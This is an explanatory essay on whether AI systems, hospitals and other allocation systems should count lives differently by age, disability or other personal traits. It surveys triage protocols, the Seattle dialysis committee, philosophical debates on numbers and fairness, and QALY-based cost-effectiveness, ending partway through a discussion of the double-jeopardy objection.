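# Should AI systems ever weight human lives by personal characteristics?

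## What does it mean to weight a life by a personal characteristic?

Hospitals, transplant networks and the makers of automated vehicles use written rules and software to help decide who gets a scarce treatment or who bears a risk of death. A personal characteristic is a feature of the person, such as age, sex, race, disability, nationality or habits, rather than of the emergency they are in. Weighting a life by such a characteristic means counting it for more or less than another life because of that characteristic. Several laws and guidelines forbid decision systems from doing this. Disability advocates, health economists, clinicians, engineers and philosophers disagree about how much these bans should cover, partly because a characteristic can affect a decision in several different ways.

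Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will almost certainly die without it. One is a woman of 70 who uses a wheelchair because of multiple sclerosis. The other is a man of 35 with no disability. Her lungs are in better shape than his, and on the ventilator she has a 60% chance of leaving hospital alive, against 50% for him. If she survives, she can expect to live about 12 more years. He can expect 44. (The figures are invented, but nothing about them is far-fetched.)

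### Four routes into the decision

The hospital might weight lives directly by deciding that a young life counts for more. If it multiplies the survival chance of anyone under 40 by 1.5, the man scores 0.75 and the woman 0.60, so he gets the ventilator. Few real policies use an explicit number, but some come close. In *Who Gets the Ventilator?*, the law professor Bagenstos (2020) quotes guidelines from the University of Washington Medical Center that made healthy, long-term survival the goal in a crisis. The center acknowledged that this meant counting the survival of young, healthy patients "more heavily", at the expense of old people weakened by long illness.

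Age and disability can also be used as evidence about short-term survival, meaning the chance of surviving the present emergency, usually to hospital discharge. The woman's 60% chance already takes her age into account; a 35-year-old with the same lungs might have had a 70% chance. A hospital that ranks patients by short-term survival still gives her the ventilator, and it would rank a 35-year-old with a 60% chance the same as her.

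If the hospital compares life-years instead, the man now ranks first. Life-years are the years a person can expect to live because of a treatment. The woman's total is 60% of 12, or 7.2, and the man's is 50% of 44, or 22. Some health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies each year by a quality weight from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). If the hospital rates life with multiple sclerosis at 0.7, the woman's total drops to about 5, and the man still ranks first. But between two patients of the same age with the same prognosis, the hospital would choose the one without the disability solely because of the quality weight.

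The remaining way a personal characteristic can affect the weighting is through a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another, and this can happen without anyone deciding it should. Suppose a program estimates the two survival chances from old hospital records, and the hospital staff had taken disabled patients off ventilators sooner than others. More of those patients died, so the program's estimate for someone like the woman is too low, say 45%, and she now ranks behind the man. This can happen even if the records don't contain the word "disabled", because a list of her prescriptions could serve as the proxy. Personal characteristics can also affect human judgement in many similar ways. *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees* cites studies of liver transplantation that found bias in the listing of Black patients, with disparities in the psychosocial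 ratings that reviewers gave them.

### Equal lives, but equal in what?

Nearly everyone in this debate says that every life counts equally, which is hard to reconcile with a direct weight for youth or health. The other three routes may be compatible with it, because the phrase does not specify what to count.

In *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, Persad (2020) holds that a hospital trying to save more lives and more years of life need only accept the equal value of all patients' lives, "and of every year within those lives". Counting lives favours the woman with the ventilator, while counting years favours the man. Persad gives saving years lower priority than saving lives, but does not think either aim insults the woman.

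Bagenstos starts from the person's claim to treatment. If the ventilator can help the woman, the hospital may not rank her below the man because of her multiple sclerosis, even if the disease lowers her chance of survival or shortens her life. He makes a narrow exception for a disability that interferes with the treatment itself or will kill the patient very soon regardless. The exception would cover an advanced cancer that will be fatal within a week, but not a condition that will be fatal in ten years. Otherwise the hospital can decide on grounds unrelated to disability, or draw lots.

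Bagenstos grants that a bus company may turn away a blind applicant for a driving job, since blindness rules out safe driving. Persad answers that the company may also consider colour blindness or epilepsy, which only make safe driving less likely, and that a hospital should likewise be allowed to consider a disability that lowers the chance of survival without making treatment hopeless. This reply works against the view that only certainties may count. It works less well against Bagenstos's other point, that people agree a bus company should aim for safe driving but disagree about what a hospital should maximise in a shortage.

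Hellman and Nicholson (2021), in *Rationing and Disability*, go further than Bagenstos and object to saving the most lives as the governing aim, because pursuing it can burden disabled people more than others even when no rule mentions disability. They would hold back part of the supply so that efficiency does not determine every allocation.

Persad and Bagenstos disagree about counting life-years, but both want quality of life left out of pandemic triage. Bagenstos cites a study in which 17% of health care providers expected an average or better quality of life after a spinal cord injury, while 86% of people who had such an injury reported one. Persad would still count life-years, because patients know better than anyone how good their lives are but not how long they will last, and forecasts of lifespan can be checked against outcomes. Bagenstos doubts that the two judgments differ so sharply,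 since doctors forecast lifespan in a hurry and under uncertainty, with whatever biases they have. Persad partly accommodates this objection by preferring short horizons, because long-run life expectancy also reflects social injustice. In contrast to both, the physician Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, recommends QALYs as a fair way to limit spending on dialysis, because they apply one standard to everybody.

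Better data could settle some of these disagreements. If survival forecasts proved accurate for disabled patients, people would have less reason to worry about biased doctors. But they would still disagree about whether to count persons, lives, years or healthy years. Hardly anyone defends the unintended penalties that accidental proxies create, but people disagree about how hard a hospital must look for such proxies, and about whether it is a fault at all when an accurate prediction harms one group more than others.

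### The no-weighting rule and the blind score

A no-weighting rule forbids a decision system from counting one person's life for more or less than another's because of a personal characteristic. A blind score is one whose formula leaves out the protected characteristics. Blindness restricts which data go into the calculation rather than how much a life counts, though people often treat it as the same safeguard as a no-weighting rule.

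Whether a score uses age and whether it weights lives by age are separate questions. Suppose a hospital uses a patient's age to estimate her chance of short-term survival, then ranks patients by that estimate alone. The score is not blind to age, but it arguably still follows the no-weighting rule, because her life counts as one life and her age only helps estimate whether the ventilator will save it. A formula that awards points for every year left until retirement age has no entry for age as such, but it still counts young people for more, just as a multiplier of 1.5 would.

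Persad proposes that triage staff not see a patient's name, gender, race or nationality, or any disability irrelevant to the treatment. They would still see disabilities that affect survival. Hiding information is meant to keep prejudice out, and Persad makes an exception where it would make predictions of survival less accurate.

A no-weighting rule also allows decisions based on the number of lives at stake. In the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a member of the German ethics commission on automated driving, explains that the commission rejected decisions by age, sex or physical condition but accepted programming that reduces the number of casualties. Direct weights plainly break such a rule, while ranking by short-term survival plausibly does not. Life-years are the hard case because one can describe the gap between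 12 years and 44 as a difference in what the ventilator achieves or in what the two patients are worth, and it is unclear from the rule's wording which description applies.

### The Seattle committee

The best-known case of open weighting involved dialysis patients and no computer. Sanford, in *What Scribner Wrought*, recounts how Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a U-shaped Teflon tube that let doctors connect a patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly without destroying blood vessels each time. A dying machinist received the first one in March 1960 and lived eleven more years. The dialysis centre that opened in Seattle in January 1962 had three machines, enough for about nine patients, but far more people needed treatment.

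The county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous citizens to choose among the candidates doctors had judged medically suitable. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962), whose LIFE magazine article made the committee famous, listed what the members agreed to weigh: age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, and "past performance and future potential". The members seriously discussed drawing straws but decided against it.

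Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Two places were opening up, and there were five candidates. The housewife on the committee noted that a chemist and an accountant had the best educations. The surgeon liked a small businessman's church work. The labor leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The places went to the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. The chemist and the accountant were not chosen, nor was a woman from Walla Walla whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle.

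The committee mixed several routes. The lawyer proposed a direct weight when he said that "a man's contribution to society" should decide. The doctors' advice to reject everyone over 45 was based on a prediction, because older kidney patients tend to develop other complications. The surgeon's remark about church work is the hardest to classify. He took church work as a sign of moral strength, and the housewife added that this would help the man keep to the demands of the treatment, so a judgement about respectability became a forecast of who would cope. Similar thinking appeared in London. According to the *Harveian Oration 2025*, Shaldon, an early dialysis doctor at the Royal Free Hospital, thought the people best suited to long-term dialysis had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income.

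The members had also asked not to know the candidates' names and worked from numbered files. This spared them some distress but did not keep income or education out of the decision.

Critics attacked the practice almost at once and, Ross reports, derided the committee as a "God panel". The most influential attack came in 1967 from David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier. According to Sanford, they accused the committee of judging people by a middle-class suburban standard. The Pacific Northwest, they wrote, was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They argued that any of the alternatives they considered, including lotteries, was better than ad hoc comparisons of social worth, though they did not claim to know which criterion was best.

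More funding ended the selection. By 1971 state funds, private insurance and donations covered every suitable patient referred to the Seattle centre, and in 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, to most people with permanent kidney failure. The country therefore never had to agree on a better way to choose. In 2009 an ethics subcommittee of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted advice on ventilators for an influenza pandemic. It cited the Seattle uproar and ruled out judgements of a person's overall worth to society. It called priority for health workers who might go on to save others "highly controversial" and left the question open. Such a priority depends on who the patient is, but its defenders say it rests on the further lives saved and implies nothing about whose life is worth more.

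### Which systems, and how far they are in use

Allocation scores are the most established of the systems in question. Organ allocation uses them every day, and Persad notes that American policy for lungs and kidneys takes survival into account, though human committees still decide who joins a transplant waiting list. A triage protocol is a written procedure for deciding who gets scarce emergency treatment first. Many American states have one, but a state can go years without using it. Bagenstos observed in May 2020 that the country had come through the first wave of COVID-19 without overt rationing.

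Triage models, which estimate from a patient's first measurements how ill that patient is likely to become, are partway from experiment to use. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage. Its main result, based on only four of those studies, is an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who did become critically ill above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Conventional triage scored between 0.065 and 0.120 lower in each of the four studies. All four were published between 2018 and 2021, so the result applies to an earlier generation of software.

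A good AUC also doesn't show that a model is fair. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients overall, and a model can do this well while underestimating the risk for one group. In an emergency department, that error would give members of the group too low a priority, but when ventilators are scarce, the harmful error is overestimating their risk of dying. Detecting either error requires checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, separately for each group. Ashour and colleagues found that calibration was poorly reported and judged only one of 14 prediction-model studies to be at low risk of bias. They cite a deployment at several hospitals, but its before-and-after design had no control group. They want calibration checks by subgroup, among other things, before hospitals adopt these models routinely.

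These models often use personal characteristics. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, includes a French study that used age and sex as inputs and a Greek study that gave pretrained language models the ages, symptoms and vital signs of 39,375 emergency patients. The Greek study used past records, so it did not affect any patient's care.

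Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but the choice between an older and a younger pedestrian comes mostly from ethics commissions and questionnaires. Language models are more widely used, though they seldom have formal authority over who gets treatment. Their developers do not write down how much each life counts, so researchers have to present a model with choices and infer from its answers whether it favours some lives.

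## What reasons are given for and against counting some lives for more?

The case against counting some lives for more usually starts from the claim that all people have equal worth. Kant held that a person has dignity rather than a price, so nothing else is her equivalent. Altman (2022), in *Kant in the Time of COVID*, reads him as requiring us to value whole lives equally. People who would favour the young, the useful or the careful think their reasons are compatible with equal worth, but whether that is true depends on the reason.

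### A coin toss for six lives

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, objects even to the rule of saving as many people as possible, which seems to treat everyone alike. He imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. If Taurek had no special tie to any of the six, he would toss a coin, because that gives each person the same 50% chance. He would do so even if there were fifty people to save instead of five.

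Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. David could keep it without wronging anyone, since the five strangers have no claim on it. Taurek infers that any other owner could also take David's side, perhaps because David is a friend. Yet liking someone can't cancel a serious duty. If the owner had promised the drug to the five, nobody would think his friendship with David released him from the promise. Taurek concludes that an owner who made no such promise has no duty to save the five.

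Taurek's reason is that none of the five would lose more than David would, and nobody would suffer all five losses together, just as many people's mild headaches don't give anyone a migraine. He would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they would be worth more to him, but with people he cares about the "loss to the individual" rather than the loss of the individual.

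In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) questions the step from what David may do to what a bystander may do. In another of Taurek's cases, the choice is between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. Taurek accepts that because the second stranger may keep his arm, a bystander may save the arm and let the first stranger die. Parfit asks whether the bystander's position differs from that of the arm's owner, and one obvious difference is that the bystander loses nothing either way. We let people refuse to make great sacrifices, but that doesn't mean an outsider with nothing at stake may refuse for them while someone else dies.

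Taurek makes an exception that matters for hospitals. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can first evacuate either a crowd at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful of people in the south, and he allows that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The islanders share the ship, and if none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they could all agree in advance to save the larger group, since this gives each of them the best chance. This reasoning fails if most people live in the north and everybody knows it, because the southerners would then pay as much as the others for less protection. Taurek thinks the policy would show them no more equal concern than one that put people with an IQ over 120 first. A public hospital's ventilator is more like the ship than like a privately owned drug, so even Taurek's premises give the hospital some reason to save more lives,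 unless some patients know beforehand that the policy will work against them.

Parfit thought that the equal importance of each life was a reason to save more people. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz, 2024) quotes his answer to Taurek: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Frances Kamm and T.M. Scanlon developed this into an argument, which *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) explains with three patients. If only Alan needs a medicine, you must save him. If Bob needs it too and there is enough for only one of them, you may save either. Now suppose you can save a third patient, Christine, together with Bob. Kamm and Scanlon argue that if you were still free to choose either side, Christine's presence would make no difference, though her life matters as much as the men's. They conclude that her presence must break the tie, so you must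 save her and Bob. Doggett replies that she does make a difference on Taurek's view, because you may now save her, and must do so if you save Bob.

Muñoz thinks equality favors neither side of the debate over whether to save the larger group. In voting theory, a rule is anonymous if swapping two voters' preferences never changes the result. Majority rule and a rule that gives every voter a veto are both anonymous. Saving the larger group resembles majority rule, while Taurek's view resembles the veto, since no number of people can outvote one person. Majority rule also lets one more voter break a tie, but Muñoz doesn't think a rule needs this feature to treat people equally. If he is right, a rule against weighting lives doesn't settle whether to save the larger group. It requires something like anonymity, so that the decision stays the same when an old and a young patient with the same prognosis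 trade places. A hospital can meet that requirement by saving the most people or by tossing a coin.

### Fair chances and small benefits

Some people who think the number of lives matters still see a place for lotteries. In an influential theory, the philosopher John Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Two patients with equal claims to one ventilator can't each have half of it, but a lottery can give each an equal chance, which partly satisfies both claims. Broome allows that a large enough benefit can outweigh the unfairness of not holding a lottery. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* applies a similar thought to a choice between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, where the extra life matters, but perhaps not enough to deny the smaller group any chance.

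*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) notes that lotteries are also quick, hard to corrupt and possible with little information about the patients. The paper argues against relying on lotteries alone, because they give the same chance to someone who can gain 40 years of life as to someone who can gain four months.

Giving people chances in proportion to their claims also has an odd consequence. Kamm, in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, imagines a man who wants a scarce life-saving drug for his sore throat. His weak claim would give him a small chance of getting it, and if he won, someone else would die. A follower of Broome can say that fairness does favour giving him the chance, but that saving a life outweighs it. Kamm disagrees, and compares a doctor and a janitor who both need the drug to live. If the doctor survives,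 he can save another person from a different illness. Kamm thinks that even the prospect of saving two people instead of one need not justify denying the janitor an equal chance. If so large a gain doesn't override fairness, she reasons, then we aren't overriding fairness when we turn away the man with the sore throat either, so fairness never required giving him a chance. But the two cases are not quite alike, because the janitor would lose a 50% chance of living and the man with the sore throat only a tiny chance of comfort, so there is much less unfairness to outweigh in his case.

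Kamm also uses the example of a sore throat to limit which benefits count. Suppose you can either save Alan, or save Bob and cure a third person's sore throat. *How to count sore throats* (Bourguignon and Mossé, 2025) defends the judgement that you should still toss a coin. Choosing Bob because of the sore throat would deprive Alan of a 50% chance of living, and no number of sore throats can outweigh that. Kamm similarly says that a missing finger gives doctors a reason to repair the hand if they can, but no reason to save a patient with ten fingers ahead of one with nine. Extra lives can therefore count even if some smaller benefits don't. The harder cases are benefits such as saving a leg, which matters much more than curing a sore throat but much less than saving a life. It is unclear whether such a benefit should ever decide who lives.

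### Lives or years of life

Persad and colleagues describe a choice between saving one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, and three 70-year-olds, who would live another 10 each. Saving the most lives means choosing the three, but saving the most years of life means choosing the 20-year-old, since the three would have only 30 years between them. It would take seven 70-year-olds to exceed the 20-year-old's 60 years. They consider both aims relevant and do not say which choice is right.

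One can also favour the 20-year-old without adding up different people's losses. Kamm describes a view on which we decide what is fair by comparing people one pair at a time. On this view, the 20-year-old has the strongest claim whether she faces three older people or a hundred, because she stands to lose 60 years and none of them would lose more than 10. Taurek rejects adding up losses, but he compares single losses himself, so his objection to counting years is weaker than his objection to counting people. His best reply would be that he measures a loss by what it means to the person, and a 70-year-old may care about ten years as much as a 20-year-old cares about sixty.

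Defenders of life-years can reply that a year counts the same whoever lives it. Kamm calls this the "simple standard" of fairness and doubts that it is enough. She cites Robert Nozick's "Utility Monster", a creature that benefits more from any resource than anyone else could. It would get everything, even though each unit of benefit counted the same for everybody. A rule about health can't go that far, because nobody can gain more than one healthy year per year. But it could still send all the help to people who were healthy to begin with, because they have the most years to gain. People with shorter life expectancies would then lose out even though each of their years counted equally.

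### Years already lived

Counting life-years takes into account only the years a person has left. In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Williams (1997) explores an argument that also considers the years already lived. On this "fair innings" view, everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, perhaps 70 years. Someone who dies at 25 has missed most of it, while someone of 85 is "living on borrowed time".

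The fair innings argument can conflict with maximising health. If a treatment would give a 75-year-old ten good years and a 40-year-old only five, counting years favours the older patient. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) points out that the fair innings argument never favours the older patient. Williams proposed a compromise that gives extra weight to health gains for people whose lifetime total of health is low. He acknowledged that fair innings calls for more discrimination against the old than efficiency alone would.

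In *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, Williams (2001) proposes asking the public how much extra weight to give people with shorter life expectancies. He imagines two groups of equal size with life expectancies of 78 and 73 years. People choose between two extra years for everyone and four extra years for the shorter-lived group alone. The interviewer then cuts the four years to three, and then to two. Anyone who still chooses to help only the shorter-lived group at two years would deny the other group two years, even though this saves nothing, just to narrow the gap. Williams wants policymakers to follow the median answer, though he knows that many ethicists distrust opinion polls.

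He then varies the two groups, which might be the children of professionals and the children of unskilled workers, or women and men. If a shorter life expectancy earns extra weight, men have a claim to priority over women, so the argument about age also supports weighting lives by sex.

Persad and colleagues propose a broader scheme, the "complete lives system", which combines priority for the young with prognosis, saving the most lives, and lotteries between roughly equal candidates. People between about 15 and 40 have the best chance of treatment, ahead of both infants and the old. They argue that adolescents have received years of education and care that an early death would waste, and have long-term plans that take a full life to carry out. The system counts the investment people are entitled to have received by a given age, so a poor teenager gets the same priority as a rich one.

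Persad and colleagues deny that giving younger people priority is age discrimination. Age differs from sex and race because everyone passes through different ages, and every 65-year-old was once 25. They say treating 65-year-olds worse because of a stereotype would be ageist, but treating them differently because they have already had more years of life is not. The appeal to changing ages works well for a permanent rule, which gives each person priority when young and withdraws it later, but less well for a pandemic that comes once, because someone who is 65 when it arrives never had priority at 25. The stronger part of the reply is that she has still had the 40 years since then.

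The lower priority for infants is harder to defend. If the person who has lived least is worst off, infants should come first, so Persad and colleagues have to rely on investment and the ability to form plans. That ability doesn't depend only on age, so the same reasoning would seem to lower the priority of an adult with a severe intellectual disability, which the system does not propose. In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) answer two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, who also put adolescents ahead of infants but on a different basis. Kerstein and Bognar would also consider quality of life and treat the sickest first, both of which the complete lives system rejects.

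Other critics reject age as a criterion altogether. Grimley Evans, a professor of geriatric medicine, reported in *The rationing debate* (1997) that older heart attack patients in Britain's National Health Service received substandard treatment, which led to early deaths and unnecessary disability. The health service magazine HSJ quotes him as calling it unethical to deprive people of care because of their age. The fair innings argument concerns choices when there is not enough for everyone, so poor treatment of heart attacks doesn't refute it. But the poor treatment does suggest that an official age weight would disadvantage patients whom doctors were already undertreating.

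A preference for the young can also rest on different grounds. Persad and colleagues contrast their complete lives system with the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a measure endorsed by the World Health Organization. They say the DALY gave extra weight to years lived at certain ages because people of those ages help society to flourish. Under that weighting, a year of a young adult's life is worth more in itself. In the complete lives system, a year is worth the same to everyone, and the young have a stronger claim because they have had fewer years. Only the DALY weighting clearly values some people's lives above others', although the distinction may matter little to a 65-year-old who is denied a ventilator.

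### Usefulness to others

The usual argument for giving health workers priority is that they will go on to save other lives. Persad and colleagues accept this argument, for vaccine makers as well, but only for people who are indispensable and whose work is relevant to the shortage. Funeral directors might be essential in an influenza pandemic, but they have no special claim to an intensive care bed.

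The best objection to giving some people priority for their usefulness comes from Kamm's example of a doctor and a janitor. Saving the doctor would save two people, because the doctor would go on to save a patient with a different illness, but it still seems wrong to tell the janitor that he has no chance because of his job. The objection is strongest when, as in this example, the further benefit lies outside the emergency. It is weaker when the person given priority makes the drug that is running short. Even then, the hospital has to predict that the worker will recover in time to help, and a person ill enough to need a ventilator may not.

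Deciding who is useful also invites prejudice. An essay from IJFAB, a journal of feminist bioethics, objected to using profession or productivity to decide who received critical care during COVID-19. It argued that the pandemic was not a social collapse and that judgements of usefulness carry assumptions about what disabled people contribute.

Favoring parents needs a separate argument, because their children will usually survive without them. Saving a parent spares the children a terrible loss, far worse than the sore throat in Kamm's case, so that case doesn't settle the matter. But a rule that counted this loss would rank parents ahead of childless patients, including those who are childless because of a disability or illness. It would also be hard to limit the rule to parents, since a man who looks after his elderly mother could make much the same claim. Persad and colleagues warn against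 writing conventional values into allocation, and cite Seattle's preference for parents and churchgoers.

Priority can also reward what someone has already done. Persad and colleagues think past organ donors deserve it because they made a serious sacrifice, while laboratory staff who produce vaccine generally don't. This argument considers more than benefit, since if two patients would gain the same from a kidney, one would come first because of her past conduct.

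### Responsibility for illness

Past conduct can also count against a patient. A hospital may consider heavy drinking because it makes a treatment more likely to fail, but to be consistent it must give the same weight to any other cause of the same risk. The argument from responsibility would give the drinker lower priority even if his prognosis were as good as anyone else's, because he brought the illness on himself.

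Williams gives arguments for and against giving smokers lower priority. If smokers had equal priority, people who took care of their health would lose resources to people who didn't. Their restraint would go unrewarded, and others would conclude that restraint is pointless. The argument against lower priority is that many other habits also damage health, and hardly anyone would be blameless if all of them counted. A hospital that penalises smokers but not skiers or motorcyclists is probably punishing an unpopular habit. If it tried to judge every habit, it would have to ask how freely each patient had chosen and how much they knew about the risks. Persad and colleagues call such inquiries intrusive and demeaning.

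The argument from responsibility has some force when two patients have the same prognosis and only one ignored repeated, clear warnings about a habit such as drinking or smoking. But it would still let someone die because of a bad habit. A defender can say that the habit weakens that patient's claim to treatment without reducing his worth, but can't claim to be counting only the benefit of treatment, since both patients would benefit equally. Disability weakens the argument further, because drinking or smoking may be a symptom of mental illness.

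A milder version gives priority to patients who agree to improve their health. Persad and colleagues group it with usefulness because these patients would later use fewer resources, leaving more for others.

### When a disability shortens life

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* concludes that ignoring disability seems irrational and unfair, but that considering it raises problems that look irresolvable. Suppose, for example, that two people of 30 need the same ventilator and have the same chance of short-term survival. One has a disabling condition that will kill her at about 40, and the other can expect to reach 80. Counting lives gives them equal claims, while counting life-years favours the healthy patient by 50 to 10. The complete lives system gives them the same priority for youth but gives her lower priority overall because of her prognosis.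 Williams's version of fair innings measures lifetimes in years adjusted for quality, so each year she gains would carry extra weight if she had long been disabled, though perhaps not enough to make up for 40 missing years.

Kamm considers a case in which one candidate for surgery would live for 20 years afterwards and a disabled candidate would live for only two, because the disability prevents the exercise that recovery requires. She thinks so large a difference might make it fair to choose the first candidate, even though this would impose a second undeserved disadvantage on the disabled candidate because of the first.

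In one respect the choice concerns only the benefit, since a nondisabled patient with two years to live would lose to the same rival. The rule therefore expresses no contempt for disability, but it may still be unfair to disabled people. Those born with a life-shortening condition are like Taurek's southerners. They know in advance that counting life-years will work against them, so they have little reason to agree to it. People who don't yet know what illnesses they will have might agree readily.

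Another pair of Kamm's cases adds to the doubt. Two patients have paraplegia and fatal heart disease, and a scarce heart drug would also cure the paraplegia of one of them. Kamm thinks it may be right to choose that patient, but she does not think this means a hospital may prefer someone who was never paralysed to someone who will remain so. *Fairness and the Puzzle of Disability* finds that many people share this pair of judgements. It calls them a puzzle because both cases involve a choice between saving someone who would be disabled and someone who would not. Kamm explains the difference partly by pointing out that the drug itself cures the paralysis in the first case, while in the second the hospital does not provide the non-disabled patient's mobility.

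That explanation seems to conflict with Kamm's verdict on the surgery. The candidate with 20 years ahead of him has them partly because he was never disabled, and the hospital isn't responsible for that either. Kamm could reply that the surgery does give him those years, whereas it doesn't give anyone the use of their legs. The reply is reasonable, but much then depends on what counts as part of the benefit.

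## Do QALYs value disabled people's lives less?

The quality weight in a QALY reflects a patient's whole state of health, so needing a wheelchair lowers a patient's QALY total even when the treatment has nothing to do with mobility. Insurers and health services mostly use QALYs to judge whether a drug is worth its price, and seldom to choose between two people in a hospital. Much of the argument about disability depends on how different those two uses are.

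### Where the weights come from

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which medicines to fund. It recommends a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, on which patients report problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A scoring table gives each combination of answers a weight. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes*, NICE committees work out what a new medicine costs for each extra QALY, and for more than 26 years they compared that figure with a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000.

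The numbers in the table come from interviews. In one common method, the time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. An answer of six gives the state a weight of 0.6. Most respondents are imagining the state rather than living in it. ISPOR's *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, an article from a professional society for health economics, cites a systematic review showing that most QALYs rest on surveys of the general population. The article compares this to asking a majority group what life is like for a minority. These surveys include some disabled people, but too few to affect the average much.

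Patients often rate their own lives higher than the public rates them, as in the figures on spinal cord injury that Bagenstos cites. *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation* (Brazier, 2005) discusses two papers on this gap. One explanation is that people adapt by learning new skills, taking up different activities and changing what they expect from life. Another is that healthy people who imagine a disability think about what they would lose and forget how much would stay the same.

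It matters which explanation is right, because a patient who has learned to live well with her condition knows something the public doesn't, while the high rating of a patient who has only lowered her expectations may hide a real loss. Using patients' higher ratings would also make cures count for less. If the public rates life with a condition at 0.6 and patients rate it at 0.9, switching to the patients' figure makes each year of survival worth more but cuts the value of a cure from 0.4 to 0.1 QALYs a year.

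Defenders of public weights reply that the public pays for the health service and that anyone might come to need it. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, points out that the public judges some states to be worse than being dead, and those states get weights below zero. Extending the life of someone in such a state then counts as a loss of health, even though people in these states usually consider their lives well worth living. That result is hard to justify by who pays for the service or who might need it. A negative weight implies that a patient's survival makes things worse, not just that it has less value than other people's, so a health service following the arithmetic would refuse to keep her alive even if the treatment were free.

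### Ten extra years

Suppose a drug adds ten years to the life of anyone who takes it and does nothing else. Someone whose health has a weight of 1.0 gains 10 QALYs. Someone with a permanent disability and a weight of 0.6 gains 6. If an insurer will pay $100,000 per QALY, the drug is worth $1,000,000 for the first person and $600,000 for the second. The $400,000 difference comes entirely from a condition the drug doesn't treat.

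The result can reverse when a treatment improves health without extending life. Pomona College's *QALY cases* (2015), a philosophy course handout, gives an example from a 1995 exchange over QALYs. Karen has paraplegia and Lisa has a limp. Each can expect to live another 40 years, and each needs a treatment that costs $10,000. Karen's treatment raises her quality-of-life weight from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 10 QALYs. Lisa's raises hers from 0.95 to 1.00, a gain of 2. Ranking the treatments by QALYs gained puts Karen first because she has more room to improve.

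*Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, by Ma, Neumann and colleagues, compared disabled and nondisabled patients in published analyses of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of 11 analyses, the disabled group gained more QALYs or the treatment was better value for them. The paper concluded that QALYs do not inherently disadvantage disabled patients. This is good evidence that QALYs don't always count against disabled people, but eleven analyses of three diseases can't show what happens when a treatment mainly prolongs life with a severe disability.

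One such case is Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys, who lose the ability to walk and later have trouble breathing. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality Adjusted Life Year Based Cost Effectiveness Analyses* modelled a treatment that delayed the disease and death equally for patients who could still walk and patients who no longer could. At a threshold of $150,000 per QALY, the justified price was 98% lower for those who could not walk. At $100,000 per QALY or less, no price was low enough, even for a treatment that stopped the disease from getting any worse.

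A life-extending treatment can fail a cost-effectiveness test even if it is free, because analysts also count the cost of the patient's other care. In a made-up example, a boy's health has a weight of 0.2 and his nursing and breathing support cost $50,000 a year. At $100,000 per QALY, an extra year of his life is valued at $20,000, so each year he survives counts as a net loss of $30,000. His disability both lowers the value assigned to that year and raises its cost, and removing the quality weight would fix only the first problem.

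### Double jeopardy

*QALYfying the value of life* (Harris, 1987) gave the objection its best-known form. Harris accepted using QALYs to choose between two treatments for the same patient. That use fits the idea behind QALYs, that most people would prefer a shorter, healthier life to a longer one in severe discomfort. But if I would prefer one healthy year to three bad ones, it doesn't follow that you should live for one healthy year while I die.

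In Harris's example, an accident victim will survive with paraplegia if he gets treatment, and a rival patient will have about five years of perfect health and then die. Both want to live as long as they can. If the accident victim's years are given a low enough weight, the rival gets priority. Harris called this double jeopardy, because the accident victim has already suffered one disaster and now suffers a second, worse one as a result.

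In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995), Singer, McKie and colleagues replied with cases like Karen's, where QALYs give the disabled patient priority, but conceded that Harris was right about some choices between lives. In one such choice, Michelle has paraplegia, Nina has a limp, and both will die without a heart transplant. Each would live 40 years with one, so at quality-of-life weights of 0.50 and 0.95, Michelle would gain 20 QALYs and Nina 38.

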